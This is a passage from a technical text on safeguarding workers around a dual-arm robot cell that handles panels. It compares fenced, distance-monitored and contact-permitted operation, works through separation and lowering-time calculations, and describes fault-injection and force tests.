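| Fenced | Nothing dangerous leaves the cell, and nobody is inside while the arms move | Strength tests of the fence; tests of the gate switch and restart interlock; power cuts with a panel in the air |
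| Separated by monitored distance | The team stops before anyone reaches the arms or panel, and a held panel can't fall on anyone | Stopping tests with both arms, a panel and a dead link; a person sensor independent of the policy; tests of the hooks |
| Contact permitted | Every possible contact stays within force and pressure limits | All of the above where it still applies; force and pressure measurements at the arms and panel edges, with faults and worst-case commands |

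An unreliable policy can run behind a fence without endangering anyone, provided the fence can stop a swinging panel or flying fragments. The remaining danger is to people who enter after a stop, so they need a safe way to lower a panel that the arms are still holding. This stage is also the best time to collect evidence about the policy. A cell that runs 4,000 hours a year would take nine months to reach the 3,000 hours needed to show that dangerous commands occur less than once per 1,000 hours.

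Monitored distance has to be calculated from the panel. With the reaction and stopping times from the earlier example, a team moving at 0.25 m/s needs about 0.9 m of separation. If one grip could fail, the panel could swing up to 2 m from the other gripper, and the worker would have to stay about 2.9 m from that gripper.

The worker can still walk under the panel after the arms stop. Lowering it 1.2 m to the floor at 0.25 m/s takes almost five seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 8 m in that time. Few factories can keep that much space clear, so hooks that hold the panel without power are the more realistic protection.

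If the company permits contact, the worker may have a hand on the panel when a message is lost or a camera fails. Testers therefore have to inject those faults while the panel presses against a measuring device, with both arms pushing the same way. They should repeat the measurements at the corners and along the edges, and with a stand-in for fingers between the panel and the bench. They also need to test the hooks with worn parts and with someone pulling on the panel. If the panel has no frame for a hook to hold, the company has to secure it another way or keep the worker out of reach.
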